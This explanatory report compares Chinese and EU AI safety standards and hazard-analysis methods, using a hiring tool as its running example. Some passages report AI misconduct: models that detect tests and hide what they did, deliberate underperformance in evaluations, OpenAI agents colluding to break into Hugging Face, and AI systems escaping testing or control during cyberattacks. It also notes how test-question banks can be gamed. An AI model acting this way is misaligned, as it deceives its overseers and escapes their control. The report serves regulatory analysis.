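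The number of users makes no difference to the score either. If one in 1,000 real questions resembles those in the test, a service with a failure rate of 8.4% would produce about 84 unacceptable answers a day before filtering if it answered a million questions daily, but fewer than one if it answered 10,000. The standard requires extra protection, in proportion to the risk, for uses such as medical information and psychological counselling, but it sets no higher pass mark for them.

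### Providers write their own questions

Scores from different services are hard to compare, even though the pass marks are the same for all of them. Each provider builds its own question bank, and the standard controls the number and subjects of the questions much more than their difficulty. If one chatbot scores 92% and another scores 96%, the second may be safer, or its provider may have written easier questions.

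The provider can also train the model on the test. GB/T 45654 suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the new score no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar questions. The model might learn to reject "Write an advert for a receptionist under 30" and still write one for "a recent graduate with youthful energy". The standard calls for updating the bank at least monthly, which helps, but doesn't specify how many questions must be new. The provider could keep part of the bank away from its engineers and use only that part for the final test.

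A provider can also pass by luck if it repeats the test, and the standard sets no limit on the number of attempts. Suppose a chatbot fails 220 of the 2,000 questions in the bank, or 11%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain 110 failures on average, but about 9% of samples would contain 100 or fewer, which is few enough to pass the manual check. A company that drew ten samples and reported the best would have roughly a 60% chance of passing. An outside tester with its own secret questions would solve most of these problems.

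### Changes between 2024 and 2025

The 31 risks and the pass marks hardly changed when the technical document became a national standard. Much of the text around them did.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Mainly for data, answers and refusals | Methods and expected results for almost every requirement |
| Pass marks for training data and refusals | Requirements | In an appendix "for reference" |
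| Users who keep entering illegal content | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets the number |
| Another company's foundation model | Its maker must have filed it | No such rule |
| Supply of chips and software | Assess its security | No such rule |
| Backdoors (hidden ways to manipulate a model) | No specific rule | Inspect the model regularly |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rule | Review content and update the model |
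| Deception, self-replication and weapons | Pay attention to these risks | No such rule |

The 90% requirement for answers and the 5% limit for data sources remain in the main text. The list of risks is now also "for reference", but the 90% requirement depends on it, so a provider can't meet that requirement with a different list.

The clause in TC260-003 on deception, self-replication and weapons had no test attached, and removing it did not change any pass mark. But it was the standard's only instruction to providers to consider AI that might copy or modify itself, or help someone make a biological weapon.

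CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both documents. In its preface to the State Administration for Market Regulation text, CSET writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. For example, the standard requires consent for personal information in training data, which would be very hard to obtain for text from millions of web pages.

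No amendment to GB/T 45654 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委, 2026) has instead ordered a separate mandatory standard on the security of AI agents. The June plan allows 18 months for the work, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework and unlisted hazards

Four of the five categories in Appendix A end with a catch-all such as "other types of discriminatory content". A tester could use that entry for advice that insults people with career gaps, but only if somebody had thought to write a question that prompted such advice. Because the list concerns content, it would not cover the hiring tool's original fault, which appeared as a score of 41 with no offensive words.

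TC260 covers a wider range of hazards in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published in three versions since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, from September 2025. That version covers job losses, openly released models, weapons and loss of human control more fully than the previous version. It pairs risks with technical countermeasures, such as excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. Some countermeasures are vague, such as the one for defects that spread from an open model to products built on it, which is only to strengthen assessment.

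Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by the system's level of intelligence, what it is used for and how widely it is used. This would help to distinguish a chatbot that receives a million questions a day from one that receives 10,000. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it in September 2026. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in use, and wider effects on society, and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also describes models that detect they are being tested and then hide what they have done to get a better result. TC260 acknowledges that this behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. A bank of 2,000 questions is especially vulnerable because a model might learn to recognise their style.

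The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. But the framework can lead to standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Until similar standards cover agents and deception, a provider can pass every numerical test in GB/T 45654 without testing for either.

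### Political content as a safety risk

Many of the standard's 31 risks would be uncontroversial elsewhere, including terrorism, discrimination and invasion of privacy. Others concern the state's interests, such as "harming the national image", which a true answer can do without injuring anyone. For example, if a jobseeker asks whether a state-owned employer has failed to pay its workers, the chatbot might accurately describe a scandal that embarrassed the government. A tester could mark that answer as unsafe, even though it might save her from taking a bad job.

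This is deliberate. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A companion standard on training data takes the same approach. CSET's translators note that the draft of that standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

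The limit on refusals makes the political rules harder to meet. A chatbot that declined every question about China's political system or history would fail, so it has to answer most of them without violating "socialist core values". The limit protects users such as jobseekers from needless refusals, but it also pushes the model towards giving approved answers on politics.

Every country restricts some speech, and a national standard has to reflect national law, so a provider in China has a reason to run the tests. But the combined score is not a good measure of safety for users. If the software company retrained its chatbot to avoid embarrassing the government, the score could rise while the chatbot's advice on age discrimination stayed just as bad. A buyer outside China should ask for the results on each risk separately.

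## The European code of practice for general-purpose models

The foundation model that would write the hiring tool's candidate summaries could also write code, plan holidays or look for weaknesses in computer networks. The AI Act calls such a system a general-purpose model and places separate duties on its maker. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards on these models. Their makers can follow a code of practice instead, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

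### Why the older standards fit badly

The process for high-risk systems in prEN 18228 starts from a system's intended purpose, but a foundation model has no single intended purpose. Its maker therefore has to consider unintended uses as well, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The boundary of the product is also hard to define, because other companies train the model further, connect it to their own software and sell the result. There is no standard way to record these dependencies.

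An engineer who designs a brake knows beforehand what it should do, but the developers of a large model discover many of its abilities only by testing it after training. Testers may miss an ability if they give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. A hazard can then emerge months after release because somebody has written better software to use with the model, even though the model itself has not changed.

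Accident data is also scarce. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a foundation model. Databases of AI incidents cannot include kinds of accident that have never happened, and because they rely mostly on voluntary reports, they contain the cases that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or most serious.

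### The status of the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all makers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to makers of models with systemic risk.

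The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

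The Commission has confirmed that signatories can use the code to show they comply with the Act, but the chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may still ask whether a signatory did enough.

### Finding the systemic risks

Every signatory has to assess four specified risks and write scenarios for how each could occur. The scenarios below are invented.

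| Specified risk | Possible scenario |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | The model helps a group without scientific training to make a nerve agent |
| Loss of control | The model copies itself to an outside server, and its developers cannot shut it down |
| Cyber offence | Criminals use the model to find weaknesses in hundreds of hospital networks |
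| Harmful manipulation | Chatbots pose as voters and tailor their arguments to each reader |

The signatory also has to search for other systemic risks by listing possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, examining their characteristics and sources, and deciding which are systemic. An appendix lists 37 potential sources: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), and 13 "affordances" and other factors, such as access to tools or weak human oversight.

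This search leaves much to judgement, as discrimination shows. Suppose 500 hiring products use the foundation model, and it describes years of unpaid care as "inactive". The appendices mention non-discrimination and discriminatory bias, and the mistake would spread widely. But a much weaker model could make the same mistake, so the maker could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it to the companies selling the hiring products. The AI Office might disagree. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), threats to fundamental rights are among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address.

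METR, an independent evaluator, reported that many OpenAI agents acted together during an evaluation in July 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The risks listed in the code cover such groups of agents only indirectly. The specified risk of losing control refers to "a model", and the one on cyber offence mainly concerns people who use a model to attack others. The list of potential sources of risk includes "colluding" with other AI systems, so a signatory should consider collusion. But the signatory could still test its agents one at a time, and Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for testing several together remain underdeveloped.

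They also find that companies look mainly at what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and less at the setting in which people use it. The same model can do much more damage with access to a company's email than in a chat window. The paper classes this limited attention to setting as a failure to apply existing knowledge, which companies could start correcting now. Identifying unprecedented events is harder, because traditional methods rely on more experience than anyone has with these systems.

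### Tests and estimates

Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The testers must match the skills of the attackers in the scenario. For example, if criminals would connect the model to hacking tools, testing its hacking ability in a plain chat window would not be enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Under the code, an appropriate period for most evaluations is at least 20 business days.

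Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model the maker can use as a reference. A maker that searches early and finds nobody qualified is also exempt, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The signatory then models how the risk could lead to harm and estimates its probability and severity. An example based on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, shows what this involves. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 small companies a year, succeed in 5% of cases and cause an average loss of €200,000. The annual damage is

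1,000 × 0.05 × €200,000 = €10 million.

If the model lets them attack 1,500 companies and succeed in 8% of cases, the damage rises to

1,500 × 0.08 × €200,000 = €24 million.

The added risk is €14 million a year. A test in which the model solves 48% of a set of hacking tasks gives none of these numbers directly. Somebody has to judge how much that ability would increase the number of attacks and their success rate, and criminals may change their methods in response. Test scores can also vary with small changes in a question's wording. Ziosi and colleagues call for more research on combining test results, usage data and incident reports into one estimate.

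The code allows signatories to describe risks in words rather than numbers, for example as "moderate", or as unlikely with a high impact. This is sensible for loss of control, where any precise figure would be largely guesswork, but it makes different companies' estimates hard to compare.

### Acceptance tiers and safety margins

For each specified risk, the signatory defines tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The signatory must justify its choices, but the code, like prEN 18228, does not set the acceptable level of risk.

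The code also requires a safety margin to allow for possible test errors, later improvements in the model and safeguard failures. Suppose a maker decides that a model solving 60% of its hacking tasks would pose an unacceptable risk without stronger safeguards. Its new model solves 48%. The scores of its last three models rose by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points in the year after release, as users found better ways to work with them.

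| Margin | Score with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | Below the tier |
| Average past rise, 11 points | 59% | Below the tier |
| Largest past rise, 14 points | 62% | Tier reached |

The code requires an "appropriate" margin and mentions the accuracy of earlier assessments as a factor. A maker could defend basing the margin on either the average or the largest rise. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks often include no margin.

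Their more basic objection is that capability is only a proxy for risk. The same hacking score is more worrying if hospitals run outdated software than if they have fixed the known weaknesses. Capability tiers also work badly for risks to fundamental rights. A model can describe carers as inactive without becoming more capable, and a more capable one may do so less often.

Companies also apply thresholds differently. Some treat a threshold as the point at which to stop development or withhold the model, while others use it to trigger stronger safeguards. In US aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so the limit is the same for every manufacturer.

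Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, such as a competitor's latest model. Small increases can then accumulate unnoticed. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk after eight releases is 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times the original. The code offers some protection, because a developer that wants to skip parts of the assessment must compare its model with one that went through the full process or was on the market before the code came out.

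Each individual risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies seldom explain how they judge the overall risk, and there is no agreed way to add financial losses from hacking to interference with privacy. They also ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. It seems that it does for signatories, since they may proceed only if each systemic risk is acceptable. Otherwise they have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

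### Safeguards that may not last

The code requires safety measures that can withstand deliberate attacks, which are difficult to build with current methods. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Developers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but attackers can often restore it with further training. Removing unwanted material from the data before training seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

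Signatories must also protect the model from theft. Their defences must cover threats including a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also cover insider threats, which include the company's own AI models as well as its staff. The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

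### Reports to the AI Office

Each signatory writes two main documents. One is its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the signatory manages systemic risk in general, including its risk tiers and its forecasts of when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The signatory must review the framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model.

A separate Model Report explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It contains the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A reader can use these samples to check whether a hacking attempt failed because the model lacked the ability or because a tool was broken.

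The AI Office should get the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers that the provider is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The provider normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The software company might therefore have to choose a model for its candidate summaries without seeing the full evidence.

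Serious incidents have their own deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

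Signatories must complete the full assessment before putting a model on the market, but companies often use their most advanced models internally first. Signatories must also run lighter tests during development, and the limits on when they may proceed also cover using the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies decide on internal use, so it is hard to tell whether these checks are enough.

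### The four responsibilities in Commitment 8

Commitment 8 covers who within the company manages systemic risk. It describes four responsibilities and gives an arrangement that normally satisfies the requirement:

| Responsibility | Task | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them |
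| Support and monitoring | Help with the risk work and check it | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the work is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU Publications Office released on 28 October, interprets these requirements through their wording, legal context and purpose, and compares them with best practices in other safety-critical industries. The report focuses on how responsibilities are divided because it finds that this most needs clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist for companies.

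The most important part of Commitment 8 is probably its separation of risk ownership from monitoring. A head of product who has promised customers a release in June has a reason to accept a small safety margin, and someone without that target is more likely to question it. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager before the crash in Tempe, and this arrangement would have filled that gap. But Commitment 8 does not give the risk executive a veto over a release, so its effect depends largely on whether the board listens to that executive.

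Two other measures support this division of responsibility. Boards must ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests compete with training for the same chips. Companies also have to promote a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report risks to the authorities.

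### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026, the Commission had listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but has to show in another way that it does.

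The Commission's powers to enforce these requirements took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

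The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that makers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their special duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* cites Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that the questions covered protection against theft by people or AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. Some makers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

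In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

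*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. Enforcement has moved from general questions to particular events within four months, but it has not yet produced a public decision on whether a company's tiers or safety margins were good enough. The most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which an open letter summarised by Uuk identifies as a weakness. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

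The incidents have also exposed a legal uncertainty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The code is clearer on this point, because its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk during development as well as after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, so they would find it hard to argue that an agent's behaviour in testing falls outside the risks they agreed to manage, even if a court read the Act more narrowly.

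## Lists of AI hazards and methods for finding them

The code of practice gives makers of the most advanced models a list of 37 potential sources of risk to consider. Article 9 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but gives them no such list. The software company therefore has to look elsewhere for ideas about what could go wrong with the hiring tool. It can look through a list that others have compiled, or use a method that generates possible hazards from a description of the tool.

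### The risk sources in the AI Act

The Act does mention some hazards indirectly, because many of its requirements respond to a particular problem with AI. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tried to extract these hazards. They first split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements, using the Act's own numbering and the words "shall", "must" and "may". They then removed 24 that impose no separate duty on companies, such as permissions and sentences that only introduce a list, leaving 87 requirements, all in Articles 9 to 15.

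Four raters then independently judged whether each requirement mainly addresses an AI-specific source of risk, prescribes a process or calls for a document. They also stated their confidence, and more confident votes counted for more.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
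| 12 Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 27 of the 87 requirements (31%) address AI-specific sources of risk, and none of these is in Article 9, which requires providers to run a process for finding risks but doesn't name any. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act leaves this work to providers by design, so checking only the problems mentioned in Articles 10 to 15 would not be enough.

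The 31% depends on how well the raters agreed, which the study measures with Fleiss' kappa. This statistic compares the raters' agreement with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of cases on which two raters agree, averaged over all pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the AI-risk category it was 0.61. If the raters put about 31% of the requirements in that category, as the final vote did, two of them would agree by chance on 0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 57%. A kappa of 0.61 then means that they actually agreed on about 0.57 + 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 83%. In other words, a typical pair disagreed on one requirement in six.

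Agreement was higher for processes (0.66) and documents (0.73). A requirement for a document is usually easy to recognise because the text says what the document must contain. Deciding whether a requirement responds to something specific to AI takes more judgement. Article 12, on logging, is a borderline case. The raters voted to put none of its requirements in the AI-risk category, yet the final list of risk sources includes poor traceability, which comes from that article. Counting every requirement in which at least one rater saw an AI-specific risk would have raised the share in that category from 31% to about half (44 of 87).

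All four raters had a background in AI engineering or research and belonged to the same institution. Equality lawyers or recruiters might well have classified some requirements differently. As the study acknowledges, the raters' agreement shows that people like them can apply the instructions consistently, but not that their reading of the law is correct. For one pair of raters, agreement on the AI-risk category was only 0.46. The raters had also practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, revising the instructions until kappa reached 0.61, which probably raised the final figures. The finding about Article 9 is more secure than the 31% figure, because anyone can check that the article names no particular hazard.

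The raters wrote 107 short labels for the problems they saw, and two researchers merged these into 40 risk sources. Several apply directly to the hiring tool, including "insufficiently representative data", "automation bias" (people's tendency to trust a machine too much) and "adversarial input". The number 40 means little by itself because some entries overlap. For example, the list includes both vulnerability to cyberattacks in general and data poisoning, which is one such attack. The list also has no entry for drift, although the supermarket group's jobs and applicants will change. Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum and advise companies to extend it.

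### A list with a process attached

Some of the same researchers had already published a hazard list three years earlier. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, took the idea from machinery safety, where European law has long included a list of typical hazards. They collected 24 AI hazards from the research literature and classified each in three ways:

| Question | Classes | Example |
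|---|---|---|
| When does it arise? | Five stages, from scoping to maintenance | Data drift arises after deployment |
| How can someone assess it? | Technical, socio-technical or procedural | A metric can reveal overfitting, but judging discrimination also takes knowledge of social values |
| Where does it need action? | The AI system or the whole application | The developer corrects wrong labels; domain experts help to choose the degree of automation |

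The process has three steps, which the team repeats at every stage of development. First, the team identifies hazards by selecting the entries for that stage and dropping those that don't apply to the product. For the hiring tool, 11 of the 24 entries cover the data stage. The software company could drop the one on synthetic data if all its CVs came from real people, but it would keep "insufficient data representation". Second, it would choose a metric and an acceptable value, such as the 2% limit on wrongful rejections. Third, it would reduce any risk above the limit and test again.

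Procedural hazards, such as a poor choice of model, have no metric, so the developer writes down the reasons for a decision and a second person reviews them. The team also records why it dropped an entry from the list, so that an auditor can challenge the decision later.

The 2023 case study shows why that record is useful. It concerned a neural network that detects a type of power-line fault that can start wildfires. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours in total. They dropped the entry on discriminatory data bias because the data contained only voltages and currents. In the entry on data drift, however, they noted that the network might perform less well in some places than in others. If it missed more faults in poor rural districts, people there would have less protection from fires, which would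 be unfair even though the data contained no information about people. The team seems to have dropped the bias entry too quickly, and an outsider can see this only because the team recorded its reasons.

The case study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the process finds more hazards than engineers would find without it.

### The MIT repository and the Eticas taxonomy

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository from MIT FutureTech, a research group. It began in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version, which has 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. The researchers searched academic databases, asked experts for further documents, followed up references and copied each risk as its source presented it.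 They sorted the risks by cause and into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

The repository shows how incomplete most lists are. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) analyzes coverage in an earlier edition, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The average document mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned more than 19. About 63% of the documents covered unfair discrimination, but only 17% covered unequal performance across groups, the term an engineer would probably use for the hiring tool's problem with career gaps. Five percent covered risks from several AI systems acting together.

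Combining several lists still leaves gaps, because they tend to cover the same popular subjects. Three documents picked at random would together cover about 16 of the 24 subdomains on average, judging by the share of documents that mention each one. A list may also mention a subdomain only in passing.

The repository's 1,725 entries are too many to work through for every product, and many repeat each other in different words, so it works better as an index. The software company could filter it for unintentional discrimination that arises before deployment, which would leave a manageable number of entries to read.

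Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that lists with hundreds of entries overwhelm people planning an audit. The July 2026 version of their Eticas taxonomy has 10 categories and 70 subcategories, and 32 of the subcategories are public. They split a risk if testing it would take two methods, and merge risks that an auditor would always test together. A typical full audit covers 10 to 30 subcategories.

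They also separate each risk from its "mechanisms", the ways it can occur. For example, worse outcomes for protected groups count as one risk with four mechanisms. One is intersectional unfairness, where a woman over 50 might do worse than either women or older applicants in general. Other catalogues often mix causes and harms, which this separation avoids.

| List | Entries | Drawn from | Closest match to the career-gap problem | In Guide 51's terms |
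|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | Research literature | Insufficient data representation | Hazard |
| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026 | 40 | Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act | Insufficiently representative data | Hazard |
| Slattery and colleagues | 1,725 | 74 lists and frameworks | Unequal performance across groups | Hazardous event |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | 70 | Experience of audits | Worse outcomes for protected groups | Harm |

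The last column matters to a company that wants to use more than one list, because recording all four entries as separate risks in its risk file would count one problem four times. The entries complement each other if the company places them along the chain from hazard to harm.

### Risk terms that software can read

Different names for the same problem also make it harder for organisations to exchange records. The software company might write "unrepresentative training data" in its file while the supermarket group writes "sampling bias", and a program comparing the two files would not match the entries.

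*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two ontologies. An ontology is a formal set of concepts and the relations between them, written so that software can process it. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides the structure, with 56 concepts, such as AI system, risk source and impact, and relations such as "has risk". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower terms, including 44 risk sources and 118 purposes for which people use AI. Each term has a permanent web address, so two organisations that use the same address mean the same thing.

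In AIRO's terms, the hiring tool's risk source is the shortage of CVs with career gaps. The consequence is that the tool ranks a good applicant 640th, and the impact is that she loses her chance of the job. The recruiters' random check is a risk control. If many suppliers described their products this way, a large employer could search the tools it uses for any that have this risk source and no control.

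AIRO separates consequences from impacts because ISO's vocabulary defines consequences by their effect on objectives. Recording effects on people separately, as impacts, prevents a company from describing a problem only as a threat to its sales.

Uptake is modest so far. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 121 studies that cite their earlier papers on the two ontologies. Of the 63 that cite AIRO, 22 reused it, and of the 58 that cite VAIR, 8 did. IBM's research division is among the users. Both ontologies are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a larger set of terms for data protection, but the researchers found only two studies that reused AIRO through it. The researchers tested the ontologies by describing three systems, including Uber's facial recognition check, under which drivers lost their contracts if the system failed to recognise them twice in a row. This shows that the terms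 can express such cases, but it doesn't help anyone find a hazard missing from the vocabulary.

### Failure mode analysis and HAZOP

A team can also start from its own product and ask systematically what could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, the team asks how each component could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. Many teams then score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide which to tackle first.

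Suppose the hiring tool's CV reader loses the dates in two-column CVs. The company might score this failure 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives a product of 224. A rare failure that would expose all 60,000 past applications might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. The second failure is clearly worse if it happens, so the product is only a rough guide.

FMEA is good at finding problems like the lost dates. It is less likely to find the career-gap problem, because the model is doing what it learned to do and no part of the tool has failed. The team would notice the problem only if it had listed fair treatment of career gaps as one of the model's functions, and in that case it would already have thought of the problem. Carmakers faced the same difficulty, which is why analysts using ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions as well as faults.

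In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team sets out what each part of a design should do, then uses a fixed set of guide words to imagine how it might do something else. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives "more", "less" and "reverse" as examples. The table shows these guide words, along with "no", applied to the hiring tool.

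| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | A CV arrives but gets no score | No recruiter ever sees it |
| More | An applicant repeats the wording of the job advert ten times | She overtakes better applicants |
| Less | The tool reads only the first page of a CV | Long-serving applicants appear to have little experience |
| Reverse | The recruiters' choices flow back into the training data | The model learns from its own ranking, since recruiters mostly open the CVs it put on top |

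The guide words make a team consider cases it would otherwise skip, and a first session needs only a diagram and a few people who know the product. But the words only prompt questions, so what the team finds depends on what its members know. "Less" could also suggest "less recent work experience" and so lead the team to career gaps, but probably only if someone in the room knew about them.

### STPA on the hiring tool

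System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at how people, organisations and machines control one another. Nancy Leveson, who developed it with John Thomas, argued that accidents in complex systems often come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work correctly. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI and divides it into four steps.

**Losses and boundaries.** The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. A loss is a violation of something a stakeholder values, so it can be unfair treatment or a breach of privacy as well as an injury. For the hiring tool, the main loss is that a good applicant misses a job for a reason unrelated to her ability. The analysts then describe the system states that could lead to this loss. STPA calls these states hazards, but they are closer to Guide 51's hazardous situations. In one such state,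 a good applicant's CV is below the cut-off and nobody will read it. The boundary of the analysis should include both the software company and the supermarket group, because each controls part of what happens.

**The control structure.** Next, the analysts draw who controls what and what information comes back. A table can replace the diagram for a small system:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
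|---|---|---|
| Software company | Trains and updates the model | Its own tests, and complaints from customers |
| Supermarket group's managers | Set the cut-off and the deadline for a shortlist | How long each shortlist took |
| Hiring tool | Decides the order of the CVs | None after training |
| Recruiters | Open the top 200 CVs, check a random sample of the rest and reject applicants | Interviews with the people they shortlisted |

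The right-hand column shows that only the random check gives anyone information about applicants who were wrongly ranked low. The managers hear about speed but not mistakes, so a faster process will look better to them.

**Unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to take it, not to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop too soon or continue too long. Applied to the recruiters' random check, the questions give:

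| Way of being unsafe | In the random check |
|---|---|
| Not done | The shortlist is already full, so a recruiter skips the check |
| Done in an unsafe way | The recruiter can see the scores and simply confirms them |
| Done too late | The group has already sent the rejection letters |
| Stopped too soon | The recruiter reads ten CVs, finds nothing and gives up |

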